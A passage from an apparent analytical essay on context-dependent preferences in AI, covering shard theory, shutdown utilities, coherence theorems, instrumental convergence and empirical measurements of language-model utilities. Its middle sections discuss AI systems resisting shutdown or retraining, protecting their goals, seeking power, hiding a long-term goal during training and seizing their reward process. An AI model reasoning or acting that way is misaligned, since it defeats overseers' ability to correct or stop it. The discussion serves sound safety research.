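The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, accepts that people's preferences depend on properties but objects that nobody has explained what it means for a context to "select" a property. Suppose you choose coffee over peppermint tea because you like the taste, and the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A model in which you care only about the colour of the cup predicts the same choice. Schwarz suggests that Dietrich and List could define the selected properties as the agent's reasons for the preference. But then they couldn't also use selected properties to explain reasons, as they want to.

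The difference-making test deals with part of this objection. If the café swaps the cups and you still take the coffee, the cup's colour didn't matter. That may be enough for someone who wants to predict your choices. The test is less useful if nobody ever swaps the cups, and it doesn't show that the properties that pass it are your reasons.

Schwarz points out that some reasons would not be selected properties at all. If someone asks why you are carrying an umbrella, you will probably say that it is raining. But you care about staying dry, not about rain for its own sake, and the rain is a fact that makes the umbrella a way to stay dry. A modeller who missed this could easily decide that rain makes you care whether an object is waterproof, which would wrongly give you context-variant motivation, like Coco's. It is more accurate to say that you always care about staying dry and that the umbrella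 has the relational property of keeping you dry when it rains, because your wants stay the same when the weather changes.

Schwarz also doubts that the model can handle framing as easily as its authors suggest. They allow "90% lean" and "10% fat" to be two properties even though the same packets of mince have both, so that a label can draw attention to one or the other. This works if two shops label the mince differently. But a shopper who finds both labels on one shelf sees two packets that each have both properties. Whichever properties the context selects, the packets share them, so the model predicts that she will be indifferent between the two. To explain why she picks the one marked "90% lean", the modeller has to count the label itself as a property of the packet.

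### Shards and contextual utility functions

Some AI researchers have similar ideas about trained networks, though they seldom use this mathematics. In *The shard theory of human values* (2022), Quintin Pope and Alex Turner suggest that people acquire their values gradually through reinforcement. When a baby happens to drink from a pouch of juice, the taste of sugar strengthens the brain processes that led it to drink. Because the baby was looking at the pouch, those processes become active again when it next sees one. Pope and Turner call a collection of such processes a shard. An adult has many shards, and each influences her mainly in situations like those in which she acquired it.

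Shard theorists expect something similar in AI systems that learn from rewards. Developers might reward a network for courtesy when it answers customers and for passing tests when it writes programs. The network might then care about courtesy with customers and about passing tests when programming, which would be context-variant motivation. One difference is that M either includes a property or leaves it out, while a shard can be partly active.

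This is a hypothesis about how values form inside a network. Behaviour alone would not be enough to confirm it, because a model with constant motivation could produce the same behaviour. Researchers would also have to examine the network's internal workings, which are the closest thing a machine has to the non-choice evidence that Dietrich and List discuss.

A simpler proposal gives the utility function a second argument, so that U(state, context) replaces U(state). An agent with fixed values is the special case in which context never changes the utility. Some supporters argue that context-dependent functions are more likely because there are far more of them. However, the formula has no equivalent of M, so it can fit any behaviour unless the effect of context is limited in some way.

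It is also ambiguous for an agent that plans ahead. Suppose an assistant values thoroughness when it works for a company's lawyers and speed when it works on the company's emergency line. While working for the lawyers, it has to write instructions for the emergency line. It will make them long and thorough if it judges them by its present context, but short if it judges them by the emergency line's context. Dietrich and List's guests never face this difficulty, because all the fruits in a basket share one context. We can't tell from Coco's choices whether he would rather have a small fruit from a basket with chocolate or a big one from a basket without.

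### Agents that can change what people want

The ambiguity matters more when an agent can influence the context. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Micah Carroll and co-authors, extends the Markov decision process to AI systems that serve a person whose wants may change. It makes the person's current reward function part of the state, so the system's actions can change what she wants as well as the world around her.

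Suppose an app decides what to show someone for two weeks. At first she values a week of news at 1 and a week of gossip at 0. But a week of gossip would change her, so that she valued gossip at 3 and news at 0. The app's best plan depends on which of her values it uses:

| Values the app uses | Two weeks of news | Two weeks of gossip |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has at the start | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
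| Those she has in each week | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Those she has at the end | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 + 3 = 6 |

An app that used her values in each week, or her values at the end, would show her gossip. Using her values at the start would protect her from that. But if the example had the same numbers with concerts in place of gossip, she would be a beginner who could come to love music, and an app that used her values at the start would never suggest a concert. The second row also has the problem from the advertising example, because it adds utilities from two different functions.

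Carroll and co-authors compare eight possible objectives for such a system and find that each either encourages kinds of influence that people would not want or makes the system too cautious. Reinforcement learning can do without a fixed reward function, but somebody still has to decide which of a person's successive reward functions should count.

### An instruction missing from the data

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) examine a case where the relevant context is a single instruction. An AI assistant learns a user's preferences from examples of her choices. It must shut down when she tells it to, and must not shut itself down when she wants it to keep working. They assume that her preferences about the task don't depend on whether the assistant is on or off, and that her preferences about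 whether it is on or off don't depend on the task. The assistant's utility is then the sum of two numbers, one for staying on or shutting down and one for the task.

They prove that the assistant can meet both requirements for every task only if the first number depends on her instruction. If staying on always has the higher number, the assistant has a reason to block a shutdown she ordered, and if shutting down always has the higher number, it has a reason to shut down when she didn't ask.

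Suppose the records of her choices don't include her instructions. Benavoli and colleagues point out that the assistant will learn whichever preference is more common in the data. If she wanted the assistant to stay on in 900 of 1,000 examples, the best-fitting utility under the Boltzmann rule, with β at 10, is about 0.22 higher for staying on than for shutting down. An assistant that acts on this utility will do what she wants in 90% of such cases, but will fail every time she wants it to shut down. More data of the same kind would make the estimate of 0.22 more precise without correcting these failures.

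Benavoli and colleagues reached this conclusion by reasoning about the model and did not train a system to test it. But the reasoning is simple and would apply to any learner that has to give one answer for both situations. Including the instruction in the data is necessary but may not be enough, because with too few examples of each instruction, the assistant could learn to obey for some tasks and not for others.

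They therefore suggest building the dependence in and letting the assistant learn only about the task. One way is to add a bonus to its utility whenever it does as she says. If the best possible result on a task is worth 10 more than the worst, a bonus of 11 is enough to make obeying the better choice. But if disobeying once lets the assistant finish three such tasks, it could gain up to 30, and the bonus is too small. An infinite bonus would not work either, because every obedient act would have infinite utility and the assistant could not tell good work from bad.

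Benavoli and colleagues' solution is a lexicographic utility. The assistant first compares its options by whether they follow the instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. This violates the continuity axiom, because any chance of disobeying, however small, makes a gamble worse than obeying for certain and doing the task badly. Such strictness would be a problem for many other rules. An assistant that put "do not kill" first could never drive a car, since every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. The researchers think shutdown is more manageable because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for what happens afterwards, for instance by having a pilot ready when an autopilot switches off.

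In Dietrich and List's terms, following the instruction is a relational property, and an assistant that always cares about it has constant motivation. Its ranking has the same form as Pauline's, which ranks every polite choice of fruit above every impolite one, regardless of size. Engineers can design such a ranking for shutdown because they know in advance that the instruction matters, but they can't design one for a feature of the context that nobody thought to record.

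## Whether capable agents would be pushed towards fixed goals

An assistant may value thoroughness when it works for the lawyers and speed when it works on the emergency line. Some AI researchers expect such differences to disappear as systems become more capable, until each system pursues the same goals in every context. If they are right, an ordinary utility function will describe the most powerful systems well, even if it fits today's systems badly.

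The claim that capable agents would be pushed towards fixed goals relies on two arguments, both made by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). One is that an agent with inconsistent preferences loses resources to anyone who notices the inconsistency, so a capable agent will remove it. The other is that an agent with a goal has reason to keep that goal from changing, because a future self with different goals would do less to achieve it.

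### A trader and two rooms

Suppose an agent values tea $1 more than coffee in room one, and coffee $1 more than tea in room two. It starts in room one with a cup of coffee, which it gives to a trader along with 90 cents in exchange for tea. It then walks into room two and gives the trader the tea and another 90 cents for a cup of coffee. When it returns to room one, it has the drink it started with and $1.80 less, so a hundred round trips would lose it $180.

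This is a money pump only if tea counts as the same outcome in both rooms. If "tea in room one" is a separate outcome, the agent paid 90 cents for something it valued at $1, gaining 10 cents, and it gained another 10 cents in room two. In total, it has spent $180 on improvements worth $200 by its own valuation. Similarly, a commuter who takes the bus to work and back ends the day where she started, with less money, but we wouldn't say the bus company had exploited her.

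The answer changes if the agent drinks only one cup, in room one at the end of the day. Suppose it makes the same two swaps and then, back in room one, buys tea again and drinks it. It has paid $2.70 for a cup of tea it could have had for 90 cents. The two rankings now conflict because they apply to the same cup, whereas before they applied to different cups. Anyone who sees only the trades can't tell which of these agents is making them. An exploitation argument therefore needs a premise about what the agent cares about, which the axioms don't provide.

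Even an agent that is losing money has several ways to stop. It could come to prefer tea everywhere, as the argument predicts, but it could also refuse to trade in room two, or wait until the end of the day to buy its one cup. The last two options leave its preferences as context-dependent as before. The pressure to change also depends on how much the agent loses, and it loses nothing unless somebody knows its preferences and can trade with it in both rooms.

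In *Rational choice*, Arif Ahmed describes a party guest who faces a similar conflict. Between two amounts of wine, she always takes the larger, but given a choice of none, one or two glasses, she would take one. The host offers her one glass and, if she accepts, a second. Once she has accepted the first, she will take the second too, so she will end up with two glasses or none. If she foresees this, she will gladly let the host limit her to one. Ahmed counts a pattern of choices as irrational only if some series of decisions could leave the agent with an outcome she would not have chosen from all the options available at the start.

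The guest fails this test, but some agents with circular preferences pass it. Someone might prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, yet be content with any of them when all three are on offer. She passes if she ends up with any one of the fruits, because she would have accepted it at the start. But if a trader charges her for a series of swaps that leaves her with her original apple and three cents less, she fails if she would have refused that outcome at the start. Avoiding exploitation therefore rules out fewer preferences than the usual argument suggests.

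### What the theorems prove

Safety researchers often say that "coherence theorems" prove the exploitation argument. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), sets out their reasoning as follows:

1. Unless an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies. (A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.)
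2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent them as maximizing expected utility.

Thornley objects that no theorem states the first premise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links expected utility to four axioms and doesn't mention dominated strategies, and neither does Savage's. The often-cited Complete Class Theorem does mention them, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Money pump arguments are supposed to fill this gap by showing that agents who violate the axioms lose out. But these arguments have assumptions of their own, and Thornley thinks one of them is probably false.

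He argues mainly against the assumption of completeness, which rules out what he calls preferential gaps. An agent that doesn't prefer either of two things may be indifferent between them, or it may have a preferential gap. Adding a dollar to one of them shows which. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets the extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album probably still can't choose when the egg comes with a dollar, in which case she has a preferential gap.

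A gap in her preferences can cost her money. Suppose she has the egg and a dollar, and someone offers her the album for both. She has no preference, so she may accept. He then offers her the egg, without the dollar, for the album. Again she has no preference, and if she accepts, she has lost a dollar for nothing. Thornley points out that she could have refused these trades without going against her preferences. She can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Having turned down the egg and a dollar, she will refuse the egg alone and keep the album, which she doesn't mind doing.

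Thornley argues that this rule protects an agent from every money pump for completeness. It also never makes the agent act against its preferences, if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and it can predict its own later choices. This may also weaken the money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity, because the versions in Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book on the subject all assume completeness.

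Knowing every trade in advance is a demanding assumption. Suppose the woman has swapped the egg and the dollar for the album when a thief takes the album and offers her the egg or nothing. Both are worse than what she gave up, so the rule permits neither, although she would obviously take the egg. Thornley answers that if an agent loses out because it didn't know what was coming, its ignorance is to blame and its preferences may be fine. This is a good answer about rationality but less good as a prediction, because a market or a training process that punishes losses will do so whatever their cause.

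Other defenders of the coherence argument say that the rule completes her preferences in practice. Once she has the album, she will never swap it for the egg alone, so she acts as if she preferred the album. This is true within any one series of offers, but if she had started with the album and a dollar and swapped them for the egg, she would have refused the album alone and acted as if she preferred the egg. Her choices depend on the order of the offers although her preferences never change, so an observer who predicts her choices from a single ranking of the egg and the album will be wrong in one of the two cases.

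A further challenge is to show that such an agent could be useful. A commenter on Thornley's post asked for a concrete example of a powerful and economically valuable system that has incomplete preferences without being stupid, and Thornley replied that he was working on it. He has since proposed training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent would have no preference between an early shutdown and a late one, so he argues that it would have no reason to resist being switched off. The proposal includes proofs about how such agents would behave, but a proof can't show that training will produce them.

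Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, also concludes that the argument from exploitation to expected utility fails. Even if it succeeded, it would show little about fixed goals in the ordinary sense. The tea and coffee drinker can maximize expected utility if each outcome includes the room as well as the drink. Those who expect capable agents to want the same simple things everywhere also need to show that the agents' utility functions will be simple, which money pump arguments don't do.

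### Why an agent would protect its goal

Omohundro's second argument is that an agent has reason to protect its goals from change. He imagines an agent that loves books and an arsonist who wants to alter it so that it enjoys burning them. The agent can foresee that, once altered, it would destroy its collection, so it has a strong reason to keep the arsonist away from its code. The same reasoning applies to nearly any goal, so Omohundro expected very different AI systems to protect their goals. Philosophers use the term instrumental convergence for the general idea that certain things, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, will usually help an agent whatever it ultimately wants.

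Predictions that AI systems will seek power depend on the systems' goals lasting. Alex Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that for most reward functions, in certain kinds of environment, the best policy tends to seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result to many other ways of making decisions. For example, an agent might be able to let itself be switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If each outcome's value is drawn at random between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is the best choice for 75% of such agents.

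Now suppose the agent knows that its values will change at random just after it decides to stay on. Its later self will choose by the new values, which by its present values amounts to picking one of the three outcomes at random. It therefore compares being switched off with the average of the three and prefers to stay on only half the time, so the bias towards staying on disappears. An agent that could prevent the change would again be biased towards staying on. It would also gain from preventing the change, because the best of three such outcomes is worth 0.75 on average and a random one only 0.5.

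However, a change in the agent's goal would make no difference if it came after the agent had chosen its final outcome. A goal only has to last as long as the plan that serves it. A language model that starts every conversation with a new goal could still work out each time that money or computer access would help. Critics therefore go too far when they say that instrumental convergence does not apply to agents with context-dependent goals. Their objection works best against predictions of long plans that span many settings.

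*Two Tales of AI Takeover* finds that two well-known predictions depend on a network forming "context-independent, beyond-episode outcome-preferences". Such a network cares about the state of the world after the current round of training, and cares about it in the same way in every context. In Evan Hubinger's prediction, the network acquires a long-term goal during training and behaves well only so that it can pursue the goal later. In Ajeya Cotra's, the network learns to value reward itself and eventually seizes control of the process that supplies it.

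### Whether rationality requires goal preservation

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), someone is instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its ends. Suppose that on Monday a man wants to learn the violin, and on Tuesday he gives up that goal and then stops practising. He did nothing to frustrate the goal while he had it, so he never failed to take the means to an end he had.

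Any good reasons he had to carry on with the violin would be reasons for having one goal rather than another, which Southan and colleagues call ends-rationality. Proponents of instrumental convergence can't appeal to such reasons, because they want their predictions to hold whatever an AI system's goals are. Southan and colleagues can accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. They deny only that dropping the goal makes the agent irrational.

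The argument works well for goals that lapse, as the violinist's did. It is harder to apply when the agent has to act to bring about the change. If Gandhi were offered a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would still want nobody to be killed while he decided whether to take it. Taking it would lead to killings, so he would seem to be acting against an end he has at that moment. An AI system deciding whether to let its developers retrain it is in the same position, and this is the case that worries safety researchers most.

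A comment on the same paper calls the dispute verbal. People who fear AI systems, it argues, fear something that wants an outcome as Gandhi wants to avoid murder, and it doesn't matter whether we call this having a goal. Another comment on *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* gives a formula for such an agent. Write V₀ for the values it has now and s₁, s₂ and so on for the future states of the world. It maximizes

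E[V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …]

where E means the expected value. The agent judges the whole future by its present values, even the parts in which it will have different ones.

Suppose the agent in the two-room example is in room one with a cup of tea and is about to spend an hour in room two, where it will swap the tea for coffee. If it judges that hour by its present values, the visit will cost it 90 cents for the swap plus $1 for having the worse drink, so it would pay up to $1.90 to stop its taste from changing. If it judges the hour by the values it will have then, it expects to gain 10 cents and would pay nothing to keep its present taste. The agent pursues its ends efficiently in both cases, but it has a reason to protect its goal only in the first, and that reason comes from the form of its values.

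So the argument depends on which kind of agent developers will build. The commenter who gives the formula expects the self-protecting kind, because people are roughly like that, current AI systems seem to be a bit like that, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that are not self-protecting. These are reasonable grounds for concern, but they are about people and engineering, and Southan and colleagues could accept them all.

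In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow offers more general support for Omohundro. Using decision theory, he finds that even if an agent's basic desires are random, instrumental rationality biases the agent towards preserving them. A bias is weaker than a requirement, so this finding is compatible with what Southan and colleagues say, but a bias may be enough for predicting behaviour.

There are also cases where an agent serves its goal best by changing it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that a very capable system might alter its own utility function to bargain better or to resist blackmail. For example, suppose the system owns a painting that it values at $100, and a blackmailer threatens to burn the painting unless the system pays $60. The system will pay, because it values the painting more than the $60. If it had altered itself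 beforehand so that it would rather lose the painting than give in, and the blackmailer could see this, he would have had no reason to threaten it. The system would have kept both the painting and the $60, a better outcome by its original values. The paper notes that this works only if others can observe at least part of the utility function. Omohundro himself listed credible threats among the exceptions to his rule.

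### Whether there has to be a top-level goal

All of this assumes an agent that already has a goal at the top. The blogger nostalgebraist questioned that assumption in a 2022 post, *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* The assumed system has one final goal that nothing inside it ever changes, and an outermost process uses all its abilities to serve that goal. Nostalgebraist calls such a system a wrapper-mind, because the goal is wrapped around everything else. Abilities such as writing code or planning a journey don't obviously need the wrapper. People are the most capable agents we know, and they seem to manage without one. After they fall in love or take up a new subject, they want things they didn't want before.

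If nostalgebraist is right, Omohundro's second argument explains why a wrapper-mind would protect its goal, but not why a system without a wrapper would acquire one.

One reply is that a system relying on learned habits has no guidance when those habits conflict or none applies, while a system that keeps track of what the habits were for can work out something new. Developers want systems that cope with unfamiliar tasks, so training might favour those with an explicit aim. This is plausible, but the aim need not be permanent. A language model can take its aim from the prompt, pursue it resourcefully for an hour and pursue a different one in the next conversation.

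Another reply is that, in the long run, a system that can modify itself may keep changing until it happens on a goal that it protects from further change. If 5% of systems with shifting goals settled on such a goal each year and never left it, about 92% would have fixed goals after 50 years, even if none did at the start. But if developers also replaced a random 10% of all systems each year with new ones whose goals still shift, the share with fixed goals would never rise above about a third.

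The values such a system protects may also depend on context. If a network with separate shards for courtesy and for passing tests could modify itself, it might preserve the whole pattern and resist attempts to make it care about courtesy in every context. Its values would then be stable over time but not context-invariant. Arguments from self-protection support stability over time much better than they support context-invariance.

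### Counting utility functions

Some people who expect AI systems to have context-dependent goals argue from numbers. Suppose there are *n* possible states of the world, *m* contexts and *k* levels of utility. A fixed utility function assigns one level to each state, so there are kⁿ of them. A contextual function does this separately for each context, so there are

(kⁿ)ᵐ = kⁿᵐ

of those, and only one in kⁿ⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾ ignores the context. With two levels, ten states and five contexts, there are 1,024 fixed functions and about 10¹⁵ contextual ones, and the fixed functions make up about one in a trillion. Real environments have vastly more states and contexts. Training starts from a network with random weights, the argument goes, so the network will almost certainly begin with context-dependent values, and training it to perform well gives it no particular reason to lose them.

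The count slightly overstates how rare context-invariant preferences are, because different functions can express the same preferences. With two levels, two drinks and two rooms, there are 16 functions, of which four are identical in both rooms. But six rank the drinks the same way in both rooms, because two more functions give both drinks the same number within each room, but a higher number in one room than in the other. When the numbers are large, this hardly affects the conclusion.

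A more serious objection is that training is not equally likely to produce every function on the list. Suppose a network learns from labelled photographs to tell cats from dogs, and its developers then show it 100 new ones. It could label these in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, only one of which is entirely correct. Labels picked at random would be right about half the time, but trained networks do far better. Counting the possible functions therefore doesn't predict how a network will label photographs, and it can't be relied on to predict the network's goals.

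*Two Tales of AI Takeover* explains that Hubinger's opposing prediction also relies partly on a counting argument, which is that there are many more ways for a network to have a bad long-term goal and hide it than to share human values. Anyone who rejects that argument because training doesn't pick networks at random should be equally wary of the count of contextual functions.

What training favours would be a better guide. Hubinger and others think it favours simplicity, and that "achieve X" is a simpler goal than "achieve X in these situations but not in those". Their opponents reply that reacting to each situation can be simpler than pursuing a distant goal, which requires a model of what leads to what. Suppose two networks are rewarded for moving from A through B and C to D. One might have D as its goal throughout, while the other might have B as its goal when it is at A, C when it is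 at B, and D when it is at C. As long as the route stays open, both take the same path and earn the same reward, so training favours neither.

If developers sometimes block the usual route to an outcome and reward networks that find another, a network that has that outcome as its goal from the start will do better. Varied training can therefore push a system towards a goal that holds across all the situations it meets. But developers also reward different behaviour in different settings. If they train a network to argue the insurer's side in one conversation and the claimant's in the next, they may produce a network whose goals change with the prompt or one with the constant goal of doing whatever the prompt asks, and both would earn the same reward.

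## Whether the preferences measured in language models hold across settings

Arguments about training can't settle whether a network's goals change with the prompt, so researchers have tried to measure those goals. They elicit a model's utilities and check whether these still fit its choices when the setting changes. So far they have varied the other options, the wording, the writing task and the person asking, and these changes do not all have the same effect.

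### Five hundred outcomes and one questionnaire

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported that language models have surprisingly coherent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and gave 23 models forced choices between pairs of them, labelled "A" and "B". Mazeika and colleagues asked each question repeatedly, in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. (A model that always answered "A" would therefore score 50% on every pair, just like a model that was indifferent.)

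They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean μ and spread σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ is the standard bell curve's cumulative probability. Suppose the parrot has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.6, and the legal right has a mean of −0.3 and a spread of 0.8. The means differ by 0.8 and the combined spread is 1, so the model picks the parrot about 79% of the time. Fitting works backwards from many such percentages to the means and spreads. The Boltzmann rule has a single β for every choice, whereas here each outcome has its own amount of noise, so a model can be sure about money and unsure about parrots.

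Larger models made firmer choices, and a utility function predicted those choices better. They also violated transitivity less often. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced cycles in less than 1%. In larger models, the utility fitted to a gamble was also closer to the gamble's expected utility. These results do not show whether the utilities guide what a model does outside a questionnaire.

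The finding that attracted most attention concerned exchange rates. For goods that come in quantities, such as lives in a given country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

where N is the number of units. If the curves for Japan and the United States both had a = 1, and Japan's b was 2.3 higher, one Japanese life would have the same utility as ten American lives, because ln(10) is about 2.3. Ten to one is roughly the rate they report for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. On a curve like this, small changes in utility make a big difference to the exchange rate. Reducing the gap from 2.3 to 1.6 would halve it to about five to one.

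### Five moral questions on a budget

The economist Avner Seror gave models much longer menus in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024). In the study, 39 models rated from 0 to 5 how far they agreed with five moral claims, including that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm and that it is acceptable to put a few people at some risk to save many.

After one unrestricted round, each model faced 160 rounds in which it chose among 100 ready-made sets of five answers. Every set totaled exactly 12 points. In one round, for example, each point of agreement with the first claim counted as 2 toward that total, and each point of agreement with any other claim counted as 1. In other rounds, a different claim had the higher weight, or some of the points were for disagreement instead of agreement.

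This makes a survey resemble shopping, so Seror could check the answers with a more general form of the weak axiom. Suppose a model answers 4, 0, 2, 1, 1 when agreeing with the first claim takes more points than agreeing with the second, and 0, 4, 2, 1, 1 when the second takes more. Each time, it agrees strongly with the claim that takes more points. In the first round, the second set of answers would have used only 8 points and left 4 for further agreement. The same is true of the first set in the second round. No utility function that rises with agreement can explain both choices.

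Some violations were almost unavoidable, because the 100 sets might not include the one that a consistent model would have chosen. Seror therefore compared each model with 1,000 series of random choices from the same menus. Seven of the 39 models were more consistent than 95% of the random series. If all 39 had been choosing at random, about two would have passed by luck, so some models probably do have something like a moral ranking. But 30 models, including one from Mistral that labeled an answer "just a random selection", failed even at the 90% level, so the test could not distinguish them from random choosers.

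In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) cite *Utility Engineering* and Seror as evidence that advanced models can have "stable internal goal and value structures". They describe Seror's study as a test of stability under repeated perturbations, but Seror varied the menu and kept the instructions and the five claims the same. He warns that small changes to the prompt might change the answers, and leaves that to future research.

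### The same choices in a news article and a vlog

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same pairs of options in five deployment contexts. In four, the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or the script for a vlog (a video diary). In the fifth, which they call neutral, it received only the question. The model could reason in writing for up to 768 tokens (words or parts of words) before it answered "A" or "B". None of the prompts told it to play a different character. The researchers collected over 1.2 million choices.

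In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, including which country has better vibes and which has a higher life expectancy. For each trait and each pair of contexts, Trhlik and colleagues tested whether a model's choices differed by more than chance would explain. They found a significant difference in 37% of 300 tests. To compare this with more ordinary variation, they also reworded the questions and changed the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. They did this with one model, Llama-3.3-70B:

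| What changed | Tests with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| the deployment context | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| the wording | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| the temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

At the usual significance threshold, about 5% of tests come out significant even when nothing has changed. Temperature therefore had no visible effect, and rewording had a small one at most. Context made a significant difference in 40% of the tests on matters of taste, and even in 31% of those on factual questions about democracy and life expectancy.

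The second experiment repeated part of Mazeika and colleagues' work with 50 outcomes concerning human lives, money, animals, world events, the power of AI systems and the model's own survival. The overall ranking stayed similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between pairs of contexts, where 1 means an identical order. Yet 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts.

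These two figures are compatible because a rank correlation is mainly sensitive to large moves. If each of the 50 outcomes swapped places with a neighbour, every rank would change, but the correlation would still be above 0.99. In the experiment, outcomes moved by an average of about 2.5 places. The 60.8% also counts any outcome that moved between any two of the five contexts, and there are ten such pairs, so each outcome had ten chances to be counted. The average for a single pair of contexts was 21.9%.

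Small shifts in preferences can still matter. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script, and for none in the other three contexts. Testing the model only with news articles, one of those three contexts, would have missed the problem.

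Rankings of world events such as nuclear war were the most stable, while rankings of animals, human lives and the model's own survival were among the least stable. This may be partly because averting a death in one region is very similar to averting a death in another, so a slight change in utility is enough to reverse their order.

Trhlik and colleagues also measured exchange rates, but used a different method from Mazeika and colleagues. They set the utility of "no change" to zero, divided the utility of one outcome by that of another in each of five contexts, and compared the largest ratio with the smallest. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest was 2.47 times the smallest. With a difference of that size, saving a life might have twice the utility of a million dollars in one context and nearly five times in another.

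Noise alone would push that figure above 1, because the largest of five noisy measurements always exceeds the smallest. The typical shift between two contexts was smaller, at 1.55-fold. Ratios also become erratic when the denominator is close to zero, because a change from 0.1 to 0.2 is enough to halve the ratio. A ratio of utilities is also different from an exchange rate in lives. If a life in one country has a utility of 3 and a life in another has a utility of 2, the ratio is 1.5, but on Mazeika and colleagues' curve with a = 1, it would take about 2.7 lives in the second country to match one in the first. The experiment is good evidence that utilities shift with context, but it does not show how far GPT-4o's rate of ten to one would move.

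The models differed in how sensitive they were:

| Model | Country tests with a significant difference | Significant changes of rank | Average move, in places | Median shift in exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 12.0% | 2.7 | 1.69× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37% | 17.4% | 1.5 | 2.15× |
| Qwen3-30B | 35% | 29.4% | 3.0 | 2.33× |
| Mistral Small 4 | 33% | 17.6% | 2.9 | 2.49× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 33.0% | 2.6 | 3.68× |

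Trhlik and colleagues call Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most sensitive model and Llama-3.1-8B the least, but the outcomes moved about equally far in both models' rankings. Fewer of Llama's moves passed the test, presumably because its answers were noisier, so chance could account for more of the movement. Claude's exchange rates did shift the most, which suggests that its sensitivity is not just a result of steadier answers.

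### Why the neutral prompt is a context too

The neutral prompt, which set no writing task, gave the second most unusual rankings of the 50 outcomes, after the Reddit post. Under this prompt, the models reasoned in a formal, essay-like style and hedged more than in any other context. The results therefore don't support treating the neutral prompt as a measure of what a model really prefers and the four writing tasks as distortions.

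A model's answer continues its prompt, so if the prompt omits the audience and the purpose, the model has to write as if for some audience and some purpose anyway. A person who receives a form with two boxes and no explanation is in a similar position. She will probably guess what kind of form it is, and answer accordingly. (Dietrich and List's function M has no default context either.)

An earlier audit by Kerche and co-workers used bare questions and concluded that ChatGPT systematically favours the Global North (roughly, the richer countries). In Trhlik and colleagues' experiment, all five models leaned further towards the Global North than on average under the neutral prompt, and further towards the Global South when writing a vlog. An audit that uses only bare questions therefore measures models near one end of their range.

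Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the answers change because the model's preferences change or because its guess about what the user wants changes. A ghostwriter might praise Peru in a travel vlog and Switzerland in a business column without changing her own opinion of either. A model that does the same may have a constant aim of suiting the reader, which would be context-related motivation.

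Researchers could separate the two explanations by stating the user's opinion in every prompt. If the answers still changed between a news article and a vlog, different guesses about that opinion could not explain the change. Researchers could also look inside the network. Mazeika and colleagues predicted a model's fitted utilities from its internal activity while it processed a description of an outcome, and the same method could be used to check whether the utilities are the same in every context.

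For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether a model's answers change across contexts because its preferences change or because its guesses do. Either way, a company that tests the answers in one context can't rely on them in another.

### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used this principle to test whether a model's preferences extend to new outcomes. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each by changing a single property. Each outcome and its six variants formed a seven-tier ladder, such as one running from a useless generator to an excellent one. They kept 100 ladders after checks by people and another AI model.

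Each model then compared every tier with 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. Counting how often each tier wins, from the worst to the best, gives a curve of seven numbers. These two differ only at the fifth tier:

| Tier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins out of 20 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 18 | passes |
| Wins out of 20 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 18 | fails |

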